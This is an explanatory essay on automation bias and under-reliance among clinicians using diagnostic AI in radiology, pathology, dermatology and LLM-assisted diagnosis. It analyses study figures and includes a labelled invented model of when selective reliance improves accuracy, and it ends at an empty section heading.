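The best-known figures on automation bias in radiology come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists gave each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

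| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced readers hardly seem to have distinguished correct suggestions from incorrect ones. They chose the right category about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and a wrong category about 80% of the time when it was incorrect, though some of those wrong answers may not have matched the AI's. The very experienced readers did distinguish between them, but still got fewer than half of the cases with incorrect suggestions right.

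The table compares cases with correct and incorrect AI suggestions, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice. As Diagnostic Imaging points out, Dratsch and colleagues did not test the readers without AI. People often describe these figures as the drop in accuracy that wrong AI causes, which overstates what the experiment measured. For instance, if the very experienced readers would have got 70% right on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 25 percentage points and correct ones raised it by about 12.

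The experiment is good evidence that wrong AI outputs can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but it has other features that make it weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. The AI was simulated, the readings affected no patients, and the 30% error rate in the main set is, as Sánchez notes, far higher than that of systems in clinical use. A wrong category also doesn't always change what happens to the patient, since neighbouring categories can lead to the same decision.

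### Overturned readings in pathology

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first without AI. Two weeks later, the experts estimated it again with the output of a real detection model on the screen. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each session, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

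The AI made the estimates more accurate on average. The mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Rosbach and colleagues then checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum tumour content for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the expert switched to the AI's side of that threshold. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected a mistake, and 38 overturned a correct reading.

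The study's automation bias rate of 7% is the 38 overturned readings divided by all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was initially wrong. The rate among initially correct readings where the AI was wrong must therefore be higher. Rosbach and colleagues note that 7% is within the 6% to 11% found in older studies from other medical fields, but such rates are comparable only if the tools were wrong about equally often.

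Comparing the 38 losses with the 29 gains also helps test the objection that trusting the AI was reasonable. If the experts had given the AI the right amount of weight, their switches should have produced more gains than losses, and on this threshold they didn't. The difference is small enough to be chance, though, and the average error did fall.

A bigger problem is that nobody estimated the images twice without AI. Estimates of tumour content by eye are known to be inconsistent, so some experts' estimates would have crossed 25% two weeks later even without AI. This probably explains some of the 38 losses and 29 gains.

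The same problem affects the measurement of anchoring. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate 0.44. But the AI's estimate and a fresh look at the image both tend towards the true percentage, so even experts who never saw the AI's estimate would have appeared to give it some weight.

The countdown made the experts rely slightly more on the AI. The weight they gave its estimate rose from 0.41 without time pressure to 0.48 with it, and a related measure of reliance also rose significantly (p = 0.017). Time pressure did not change how often experts overturned a correct reading; they did so 19 times in each condition. The resulting answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but 19 cases per condition are too few for the difference to be reliable. A countdown on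 every image is also an odd way to simulate a long list of waiting cases.

### False alarms on brain scans

Kim and colleagues tested commission errors with commercial aneurysm-detection software. In a crossover design, nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. Ten of the scans had at least one false alarm, usually over a normal loop or branch of an artery. The radiologists had to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

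Three of the readers were residents with at most a year of experience in neuroradiology. Without AI, they rated the locations of the software's false alarms as certainly free of aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings. When they saw the false alarms, they gave this rating in only 7 of 30, and they recommended follow-up MRI scans 21 times instead of 9. The three board-certified radiologists with moderate neuroradiology experience gave this rating 18 times without AI and 14 times with it, which was not a statistically significant change. The three neuroradiologists gave it in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

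The residents also gained the most from the software. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though the fall was not statistically significant. Without AI they had missed almost a third of the aneurysms, so it was reasonable for them to take the marks seriously, but they also suspected aneurysms in more healthy arteries. Because only about 2% of people have aneurysms, the ratio of false alarms to real findings would be much higher in practice than in this set.

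### Cancers that the software missed

The largest recent effect comes from omission errors. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues) describes an eye-tracking experiment with ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read the mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the main figures from the full results, which appeared in July 2026.

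The test set had 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI had missed. On those 14, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it (p = 0.002). A typical reader found 10 of them alone and 5 or 6 with the AI. The readers could find most of these cancers on their own, so the difficulty of the images can't explain the drop.

On the 14 cancer-free cases that the AI wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it (p = 0.004). On one healthy woman's mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious spot when reading alone. Only two did with AI, even though the software displayed three false marks. Those marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and the low scores may have reassured the readers more than the marks alarmed them.

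Sensitivity would also fall and specificity rise if the readers had simply become less willing to recall women in the second session. In the Swedish experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, AI similarly reduced both the number of cancers found and the number of healthy women recalled. If greater reluctance to recall explains part of the result, the missing marks do not account for all of the 32-point drop. The change in sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the AI did flag would help separate the two explanations.

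The eye-tracking results fit with complacency, but the differences were tiny. When reading the missed cancers with AI, the readers made 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Such small changes seem unlikely to account for four or five extra missed cancers per reader. The readers may have looked at the cancers and decided they were harmless.

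There is a good case that the readers' trust in the software was reasonable. Of the 20 cases that the AI called negative, 14 had cancer, compared with only about 1 in 1,500 unflagged women in the screening example at the start. A reader who habitually relaxes when the software finds nothing would therefore do well in an ordinary clinic but very badly in this experiment. The missed cancers still matter, because screening also produces a small number of such cases, and those patients need the reader to disagree with the software.

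The researchers suggest that vendors should focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may be able to dismiss false marks. They add that vendors should do this without adding marks, because cases with at least four marks took a median of 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none. Simply lowering the threshold for marking would probably produce more marks.

### Fetal ultrasound figures that do not add up

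*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026) tested software from Sonio, a French company that employs some of the researchers. Thirteen US physicians looked for eight kinds of abnormality in 750 still images, once without AI and once with it. With AI, average sensitivity rose from 54% to 89% and specificity from 81% to 88%. The paper also reports what happened when the AI was wrong.

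The AI disagreed with the reference answer in 12% of cases. The paper classes 26% of these disagreements as false negatives and 64% as false positives, which leaves 10% unexplained, so the breakdown needs checking. The software could also return "can't be analyzed" for two of the eight findings, which might account for the gap, but this explanation isn't in the paper.

For false negatives, the physicians followed the AI in 70% of cases and disagreed in 30%. For false positives, the figures in the results section are 76% followed and 30% not followed, which add up to 106%. In the discussion section, the share that physicians correctly rejected is 23% in one place and 24% in another. Most likely, they followed 76% and rejected 24%, and the 30% was copied by mistake from the false negatives. Until the researchers correct the paper, it's safest to say that physicians followed the AI in roughly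 three-quarters of false positives.

Even the corrected figure would not be a rate of automation bias, because it measures how often physicians agreed with the AI, not how often they changed their answers because of it. Working alone, the same physicians missed 46% of the abnormalities, so many of them would presumably have missed the AI's false negatives anyway. False alarms are better evidence of the AI's influence, because physicians reading alone raised them on about 19% of negative assessments, far below 76%. However, the images that the AI misread were probably more confusing than most. Comparing each physician's readings of the same misread image with and without the AI would show how much it changed their answers.

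These were also still images in a viewer. No experiment has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong AI output during live scanning, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*.

### Do explanations help?

Showing clinicians why the AI reached its answer could reduce automation bias by helping them recognise bad reasoning, but only if the explanation makes a wrong output look less convincing than a correct one.

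An earlier trial of chest X-ray reading, in 2022 with 220 US physicians, found little sign of that. Each physician read eight cases with simulated AI advice, which was wrong in two. Some received local explanations, which put a box around the part of the image behind the diagnosis. Others received global explanations, which showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was correct, the physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. When it was wrong, they were right only 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with comparison images, which was not a significant difference. Boxes led physicians to agree with the AI faster, whether or not it was right.

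Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found the same trade-off more clearly in an experiment where 623 lay people had to tell melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The AI was right in ten. The table shows how participants' accuracy changed, in percentage points, once they saw the AI's output.

| What accompanied the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
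|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap of important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Written explanations performed better overall only because the AI was right so often. If people responded the same way to a less accurate tool, written explanations would lose their advantage over a bare confidence score once the tool's accuracy fell below about 58%.

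Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, identifying which of many skin conditions a photograph showed. With AI, the physicians' first answer was correct 21.5 percentage points more often. Wrong AI outputs barely changed their accuracy, whatever the type of explanation, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient to the AI's errors.

This conclusion is doubtful because the physicians' first answer was correct only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has been misled, but their score stays at zero. The share of physicians who adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would be a much better test.

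Written explanations did make the physicians' confidence correspond more closely to whether they were right. Their accuracy improved less with written explanations than with the bare output (17.7 points against 25.8), but the difference was not statistically significant.

The most encouraging evidence for explanations comes from a 2026 study by Pesapane and colleagues, which gave radiologists deliberately wrong AI recommendations. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that radiologists followed 36.1% of these recommendations when they saw them before answering. When they answered first, they changed their answer to match the AI's in 33.9% of cases. Adding heatmaps reduced these rates to 17.8% and 17.2%, respectively.

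Heatmaps helped there but not in the other experiments, possibly because a trained radiologist can verify what they highlight. If a heatmap highlights ordinary tissue, the radiologist can see that the recommendation has no basis, while a lay person looking at a mole can't. However, the physicians in the chest X-ray trial also had boxes to verify and still did badly with wrong advice. The wrong recommendations in the two experiments may have differed in how plausible they were.

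Most explanations are approximations that software produces after the prediction, and Sánchez points out that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. A convincing explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Dratsch has suggested other measures to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA): showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions.

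### What experience protects against

Experience helps most clearly against false marks that a clinician can inspect. When AI boxed a normal arterial loop, the neuroradiologists in Kim and colleagues' study recognised it as normal and dismissed it as often as they had without AI. The breast screening readers, also very experienced, rejected more false AI marks than false suspicions of their own.

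Experience helps less when the output is a conclusion with nothing to inspect. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, very experienced radiologists resisted the wrong categories better than less experienced radiologists did, but still got more than half of those cases wrong. Experience may not help much when the software marks nothing, because the reader has no particular place to look and no claim to disagree with. The screening readers had a median of 14 years' experience, yet with the software they missed cancers that they had found without it.

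In the pathology experiment, more experienced experts relied on the AI less. On a reliance scale from 0 to 1, the estimated difference between those with under five years' experience and those with over fifteen was about 0.18. But only two of the 28 experts had under five years' experience, and lower reliance also means ignoring more good advice. Confidence was a poor safeguard, because experts who were surer of their unaided estimates relied on the AI only slightly less, and those who were surer of their answers with AI relied on it more.

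Wrong AI output doesn't seem to help qualified clinicians either. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, gave student and qualified radiographers heatmaps and a yes-or-no diagnosis for X-rays of the arm and hand. The AI was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. When the AI was wrong, its feedback did not improve accuracy in either group. The feedback also did not help students on X-rays that showed an injury or disease.

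People who are weaker at a task may be both the most likely to need AI and the most likely to be misled by it. Xu and colleagues report that "deferential" participants, who got no case right when the AI was wrong, had been less accurate before they saw its output. This partly follows from how the group was defined, because a physician with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI would still get two misleading cases wrong about 78% of the time and count as deferential. The aneurysm study avoids this problem because it grouped readers by training before they read anything. Its residents had both the largest gain in sensitivity and the strongest response to false alarms.

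## Selective reliance: when the freedom to ignore AI raises accuracy

Selective reliance means following the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong. How selective a clinician needs to be depends on how often the clinician and the AI disagree and which of them is usually right when they do.

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, such as whether a scan shows cancer, every case belongs in one of four cells if we know what the clinician would have answered alone. The numbers here, and in the calculations based on them, are invented.

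| Per 1,000 cases | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right alone | 740 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong alone | 120 | 80 |

Of 1,000 cases, the clinician alone gets 800 right and the AI gets 860. In 740 cases the AI only confirms the clinician's correct answer. In 80 cases both give the same wrong answer, so the AI can't correct the clinician. The AI can change the result only in the remaining 180 cases, where the two disagree. Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that an algorithm has to contradict physicians to outperform them, but physicians don't know what to do with information that contradicts them.

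### The arithmetic of following and ignoring

Let *A* be the share of cases in which only the AI is right, and *B* the share in which only the clinician is right. The clinician switches to the AI's answer at a rate of *r₁* in the *A* cases and *r₀* in the *B* cases. Every switch in an *A* case gains a correct diagnosis and every switch in a *B* case loses one, so

$$\text{change in accuracy} = A\,r_1 - B\,r_0$$

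With *A* = 120 and *B* = 60 per 1,000, a clinician who switches in 60% of the *A* cases and 40% of the *B* cases gains 72 correct diagnoses and loses 24. The net gain of 48 raises accuracy from 80% to 84.8%.

This clinician is selective and does better with the AI than without it, but would do better still by copying it every time, which gives 86%. By ignoring some outputs, the clinician blocked 36 of the AI's errors but also threw away 48 of its correct answers. The freedom to ignore the AI beats always following it only if

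$$B\,(1 - r_0) > A\,(1 - r_1)$$

Here *A* is twice *B*, so to be more accurate than the AI, the clinician has to reject wrong outputs at more than twice the rate of correct ones. The clinician actually rejected 60% of the wrong outputs and 40% of the correct ones. If the clinician had rejected 90% of the wrong outputs and still 40% of the correct ones, the net gain would have been 66 and accuracy would have reached 86.6%, slightly above the AI's own.

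The same behaviour can do harm with a worse tool. If the 120 and the 60 were exchanged, making the AI less accurate than the clinician, switching rates of 60% and 40% would reduce correct diagnoses by 12 per 1,000.

### What a switch adds

So far the clinician has seen every output. With an on-demand display, the clinician first decides whether to look. Call the consultation rate *c₁* in the cases where only the AI is right and *c₀* in those where only the clinician is right. Then

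$$\text{change in accuracy} = A\,c_1\,r_1 - B\,c_0\,r_0$$

| How often the clinician looks | Gained | Lost | Net change per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 72 | 24 | +48 |
| Half the time in both kinds of case | 36 | 12 | +24 |
| 70% where only the AI is right, 30% where only the clinician is | 50.4 | 7.2 | +43.2 |
| 90% where only the AI is right, 30% where only the clinician is | 64.8 | 7.2 | +57.6 |

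Looking at the AI's output in a random half of cases halves the benefit. More surprisingly, the clinician in the 70% and 30% row can partly tell when the AI will help, yet still does worse than with an always-on display. Skipping the AI gives up some of the 72 gains to avoid some of the 24 losses, so it raises accuracy above the always-on level only if the clinician skips harmful outputs at more than three times the rate of helpful ones.

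Being able to switch off the AI helps only if clinicians can reliably predict, before seeing its advice, when that advice will help. They have to judge from the case itself, their own doubts and what they know about the tool's weaknesses.

The formulas' most important assumption is that the AI does not change how the clinician searches. There is good reason to doubt this, since boxes on chest X-rays drew radiologists' eyes, and breast screening readers using AI missed cancers they had found without it. With a switch, clinicians who know the software is a click away may read less carefully even when it is off. If that lost 10 correct answers per 1,000, it would cancel the 9.6-answer advantage that the best row of the table has over an always-on display.

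Other simplifying assumptions are that the clinician never abandons an answer the AI agrees with, and follows an output equally often whether it appeared automatically or on request. In practice, people who ask for advice may be more willing to take it. The formula also counts missed cancers and false alarms equally. Applying it separately to people with and without the disease avoids this problem and gives the changes in sensitivity and specificity.

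### Filling in the table with real readings

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) recorded enough detail in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* to fill the four cells with real numbers. Eight practising radiologists each read 75 prostate MRI scans, 23 of which showed cancers serious enough to need attention. For each scan, they recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and any outline it had drawn around a lesion, and then kept or changed their answer. Biopsies supplied the correct answers. The counts below are calculated from the paper's breakdown of the 600 readings.

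| 600 readings | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right at first | 307 | 72 |
| Radiologist wrong at first | 109 | 112 |

The radiologists switched to the AI's answer in 29 of the 109 readings where only the AI was right (27%) and in 8 of the 72 where only they were right (11%). So they were selective, and the formula gives a net gain of 21 correct readings. The actual gain was 18, because one radiologist dropped three correct cancer diagnoses that the AI had agreed with.

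The radiologists' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66.2%, while the AI alone scored 69.3%. Their main problem was under-reliance, or rejecting correct outputs. They kept a wrong answer 80 times after the AI had given them the right one. Over-reliance, or following wrong outputs, led to only 8 wrong readings.

The percentages are less certain than 600 readings would suggest, because all eight radiologists read the same scans. The 11% depends on how they reacted to just the 23 scans that the AI got wrong. The radiologists had also just committed to an answer, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

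### Why a low acceptance rate proves little

Altogether, the radiologists accepted the AI's answer in 37 of 181 disagreements, or 20%. We can't tell from this rate alone whether they were being stubborn. In the earlier invented example with 180 disagreements, three clinicians might each accept the AI's answer in 36 of them.

| Outputs accepted | Share of correct outputs accepted | Share of wrong outputs accepted | Net change per 1,000 |
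|---|---|---|---|
| 36 correct, 0 wrong | 30% | 0% | +36 |
| 24 correct, 12 wrong | 20% | 20% | +12 |
| 0 correct, 36 wrong | 0% | 60% | −36 |

All three have an acceptance rate of 20%. One never accepts a wrong output, one can't tell good outputs from bad, and one clearly over-relies on the AI.

The right acceptance rate also depends on the tool. In screening, where few flags are correct, a radiologist is right to dismiss most of them. The prostate result shows under-reliance because the AI was right in 109 of the 181 disagreements and the radiologists' final accuracy was lower than the AI's.

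High agreement is just as hard to interpret. The radiologists' final answers matched the AI's in 75.5% of readings, but their first answers had already matched it in 69.8%. A hospital that logged only the final report and the AI output could not tell that the software had caused little of the agreement.

### Good predictions that did not help

The largest experiment on this question is Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. In it, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, with or without AI predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart or the centre of the chest. The researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer, so "accuracy"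 here means agreement with those experts.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that optimally combined a radiologist's reading with the AI's prediction would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed the average gap between those predictions and the radiologists' estimates by 18%, but it didn't improve the radiologists' average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced their error by 4%.

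Distrust doesn't seem to explain this, since only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate. Carelessness doesn't seem to either, since paying some participants for accuracy made no significant difference.

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. Radiologists improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, and got worse when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. They also improved when they had been unsure themselves, and got worse when they had been confident that nothing was there.

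The effect of the radiologists' own uncertainty is the best argument here for letting them switch the AI off, because they know how unsure they are before they see its output. Consulting the AI when in doubt might cover many of the cases where it helps, though I'm cautious about the size of the effect.

The unaided reading used to sort the cases was also the baseline, so random variation in that reading could produce part of the pattern. A radiologist who estimates a probability of 50% one day will often be closer to the truth on another day, with or without AI.

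Clinicians can't use the AI's uncertainty to decide whether to look at its output, because the uncertainty is part of that output. Software could withhold low-confidence predictions, but then the clinician would no longer be making the choice.

### Too little weight, and evidence counted twice

Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how radiologists combine the AI's evidence with their own. It works with odds, so a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4:

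$$\log(\text{odds with AI}) = b \cdot \log(\text{strength of AI evidence}) + d \cdot \log(\text{odds without AI})$$

The strength of the AI evidence is how many times more common such a prediction is in patients with the finding than in those without it. Someone who used both sources perfectly would have *b* = *d* = 1. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88.

Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 20% and then sees an AI prediction that is ten times as common in patients who have the finding as in those who don't. If the radiologist gives full weight to both sources, the estimate should rise to 71%. With the fitted weights, it rises to only 35%. The paper calls this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

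Underweighting alone would make the AI less useful but not harmful, since the radiologist would still move in the right direction. The harm comes from radiologists behaving as though the AI's prediction were entirely new evidence. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so their opinions overlap, and the 71% in the example would be correct only if they didn't.

Suppose 10% of patients have a particular finding. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates a 40% chance that the patient has it, and the AI predicts 30%. Because 30% is well above 10%, the radiologist takes it as support and raises the estimate. But the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow and gives it less weight, which may be a reason to lower the estimate. In the experiment, when the AI's prediction lay between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas the model of perfect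 use would have lowered them.

The same radiologists therefore gave good predictions too little weight and adjusted their assessments in the wrong direction when predictions were ambiguous. Telling them to trust the AI more would address only the first problem, and telling them to trust it less would make that problem worse.

Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI. In this scheme the AI's prediction determines who decides each case, so the scheme offers little support for letting each radiologist choose whether to use AI.

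### Nobody knows in advance who will benefit

In the chest X-ray experiment, 48% of radiologists improved with AI, so a hospital could gain a lot if it were able to give the AI only to radiologists who use it well.

In a 2024 analysis of 140 radiologists from the same experiment, years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools failed to predict who would benefit from AI, separately or together. When a statistical model used all three to divide the radiologists into two groups, error fell by 0.07 points on a 100-point scale in the group likely to benefit more and by 0.09 points in the group likely to benefit less.

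Accuracy without AI didn't reliably predict the benefit either. When the researchers used the same cases to measure both skill and benefit, weaker radiologists seemed to gain much more. But someone who has bad luck on a set of cases looks unskilled, and when they do better on the same cases next time, the improvement looks like a benefit of the AI. With separate cases for the two measurements, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

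These radiologists were all qualified, so the result is compatible with the large gains among residents in the brain aneurysm experiment. But it counts against rules such as reserving the AI for the less experienced half of a department. Agarwal and colleagues cite a promising 2026 finding that radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more from AI. Clinicians who can switch the AI off also need a realistic idea of their own accuracy to decide when to do so.

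### Feedback did not fix under-reliance

Clinicians might learn from experience when to follow the AI. Chen and colleagues tested teaching this directly. At least 30 days after the first session, each radiologist saw a summary of their own accuracy, the AI's accuracy and their accuracy with its help, including how many of their changes of mind had been right. After answering a mandatory question about these figures, they read 100 scans with the AI's diagnosis visible from the start.

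On the 50 scans that appeared in both sessions, the radiologists' accuracy with AI was 65.7% before the feedback and 64.7% after it, compared with 70.0% for the AI alone. The timing of the AI output changed along with the feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but the two changes together didn't bring the radiologists up to the AI's accuracy. The radiologists' average rating of the AI's accuracy fell from 2.4 to 2.1 out of 5.

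Some clinicians said the AI did poorly on lesions in the transition zone, the inner part of the prostate, and that people handled poor-quality images better than it did. If these observations are correct, they could help a clinician decide when to consult such a tool.

In the second session, the radiologists overruled the AI in 173 of 800 readings and were right in 61 of them (35%). The result looks very different depending on what they overruled:

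| What the radiologist overruled | Times overruled | Radiologist right | Share of the AI's errors of this kind caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI said cancer | 72 | 46 (64%) | 46 of 160 (29%) |
| AI said no cancer | 101 | 15 (15%) | 15 of 32 (47%) |

Chen and colleagues conclude that radiologists were better at catching the AI's false alarms than its missed cancers. Radiologists were right more often when they overruled the AI's positive results than its negative ones, but they caught a larger share of its missed cancers than of its false alarms. In catching 15 missed cancers, they added 86 false alarms, so overruling the AI's negative results caused far more errors than it corrected. Whether patients were worse off overall depends on how much more harmful a missed cancer is than an unnecessary biopsy.

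### Physicians who saw the AI fail and still believed it

While radiologists in the prostate study trusted a good AI too little, physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) trusted an AI that was wrong too much. The physicians were asked to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

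The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Label: high sensitivity | Label: low sensitivity |
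|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 |

Vinas and colleagues take the correct ratings to be 50 for the working drug and 0 for the useless one, the differences in recovery rates with and without treatment. Some physicians may instead have taken "effectiveness" to mean the share of treated patients who recovered. They would then have answered 70, close to the ratings for the high-sensitivity group. The gap of about 20 points between the labels is harder to explain this way, because it should be zero on either reading.

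Physicians could have seen evidence that the labels were wrong. With the working drug, an average physician treated about 17 low-sensitivity patients and would have seen about 12 of them recover, the same proportion as in the other group. But physicians who followed the labels had fewer chances to learn this, because they gave the drug less often to the patients whose recovery could have proved the label wrong.

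The researchers themselves discuss a more charitable interpretation. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or how the AI had been tested, and medical training encourages them to respect established classifications, so it was reasonable to defer to the labels at first. It's less clear why the labels still shaped their ratings of the drug after 60 results, though they might have been more critical with a real disease they already knew about.

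Clinicians rarely get feedback this quick or complete. As Agarwal and colleagues note, many chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, whether a patient gets it often depends on the radiologist's recommendation. A radiologist who wrongly clears a patient because the AI found nothing may never see the test result that would have revealed the mistake.

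## Whether choosing when to consult protects against wrong advice

Clinicians who choose when to consult an AI are arguably safer from its errors than clinicians who always see its output. They would consult it only when unsure, so wrong advice would reach few of their decisions. Because they would be seeking help with a particular doubt, they would also check the advice and catch much of what was wrong.

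The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that the AI's errors don't cluster in the cases clinicians find hard. Suppose a clinician sees 60 easy cases and 40 hard ones, and the AI is wrong in 3 of the easy cases and 12 of the hard ones. Consulting it only in the hard cases avoids 60% of its outputs but only 3 of its 15 errors. Consulting the AI in those cases may still be sensible, since the clinician most needs help with them, but being selective has done little to help the clinician avoid wrong advice.

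### Do clinicians consult AI when they are unsure?

Choosing when to consult a tool could plausibly protect clinicians against wrong advice, but there is little direct evidence that it does. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, asked 259 US hospital clinicians about their experience with decision support tools. Of the 78 who had used one in practice, 27 said they did so rarely, for specific patients with difficult cases. Another 43 used the tools for 10% to 40% of patients, and only four used them more often.

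The questionnaire combined "rarely" and "difficult cases" into a single answer, so it can't show whether the more frequent users also chose to use decision support for their harder patients. The questions also covered decision support in general, including simple automatic alerts.

Consulting the AI when unsure is probably a good habit, as the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues suggested. But this habit doesn't help clinicians who are confident and wrong, because they don't consult the AI.

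Clinicians who choose when to consult AI can also miss good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in which some physicians had access to GPT-4 and others had only conventional resources. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), access did not improve diagnostic reasoning by a statistically significant amount, even though GPT-4 did well by itself. In a later trial on treatment decisions, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer.

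### An optional chatbot with planted errors

The trial that comes closest to testing the argument took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned it to measure automation bias among physicians using ChatGPT, and the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. (Later papers, such as *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), cite the trial as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning among Physicians Trained in AI Literacy*.)

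The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions, or vignettes. They could use conventional diagnostic resources and, if they wished, open a recommendation from GPT-4o.

Half of the physicians had access to GPT-4o's six recommendations unaltered. The other half had access to a version in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of them. Three other physicians scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group an answer came from.

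| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The statistical adjustment makes both differences larger than the raw gaps, which are 11.6 and 14.4 points.

These averages probably understate the effect of the errors on the vignettes that contained them. If the two groups did equally well on the three vignettes where both had sound advice, the whole raw gap in reasoning scores came from the other three. The groups would then have scored roughly 85% and 62% on those three, a difference of about 23 points.

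As in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, this gap includes both the harm from wrong advice and the help from correct advice. The trial could not separate the two because it had no group without AI.

The study also had no group that was required to read the advice, and this is the limitation that matters most for the argument. If such a group had scored 65% with the same planted errors, the freedom to decline advice would have prevented a good part of the harm. A score of 73% would have meant that the freedom made no difference, and 78% would have meant that it made things worse, which could happen if asking for advice makes people more willing to accept it.

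According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% never saw a recommendation, the errors must have affected those who did more than the group averages suggest. The figure counts participants rather than vignettes, so it doesn't show whether physicians consulted ChatGPT on the cases they found hardest.

The trial is therefore good evidence that training and the freedom to decline are not enough to protect physicians from wrong advice. It doesn't show whether the freedom to decline helped at all. The trial was also small, and half of the recommendations the misled group received were wrong.

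### Checking advice without a firm opinion

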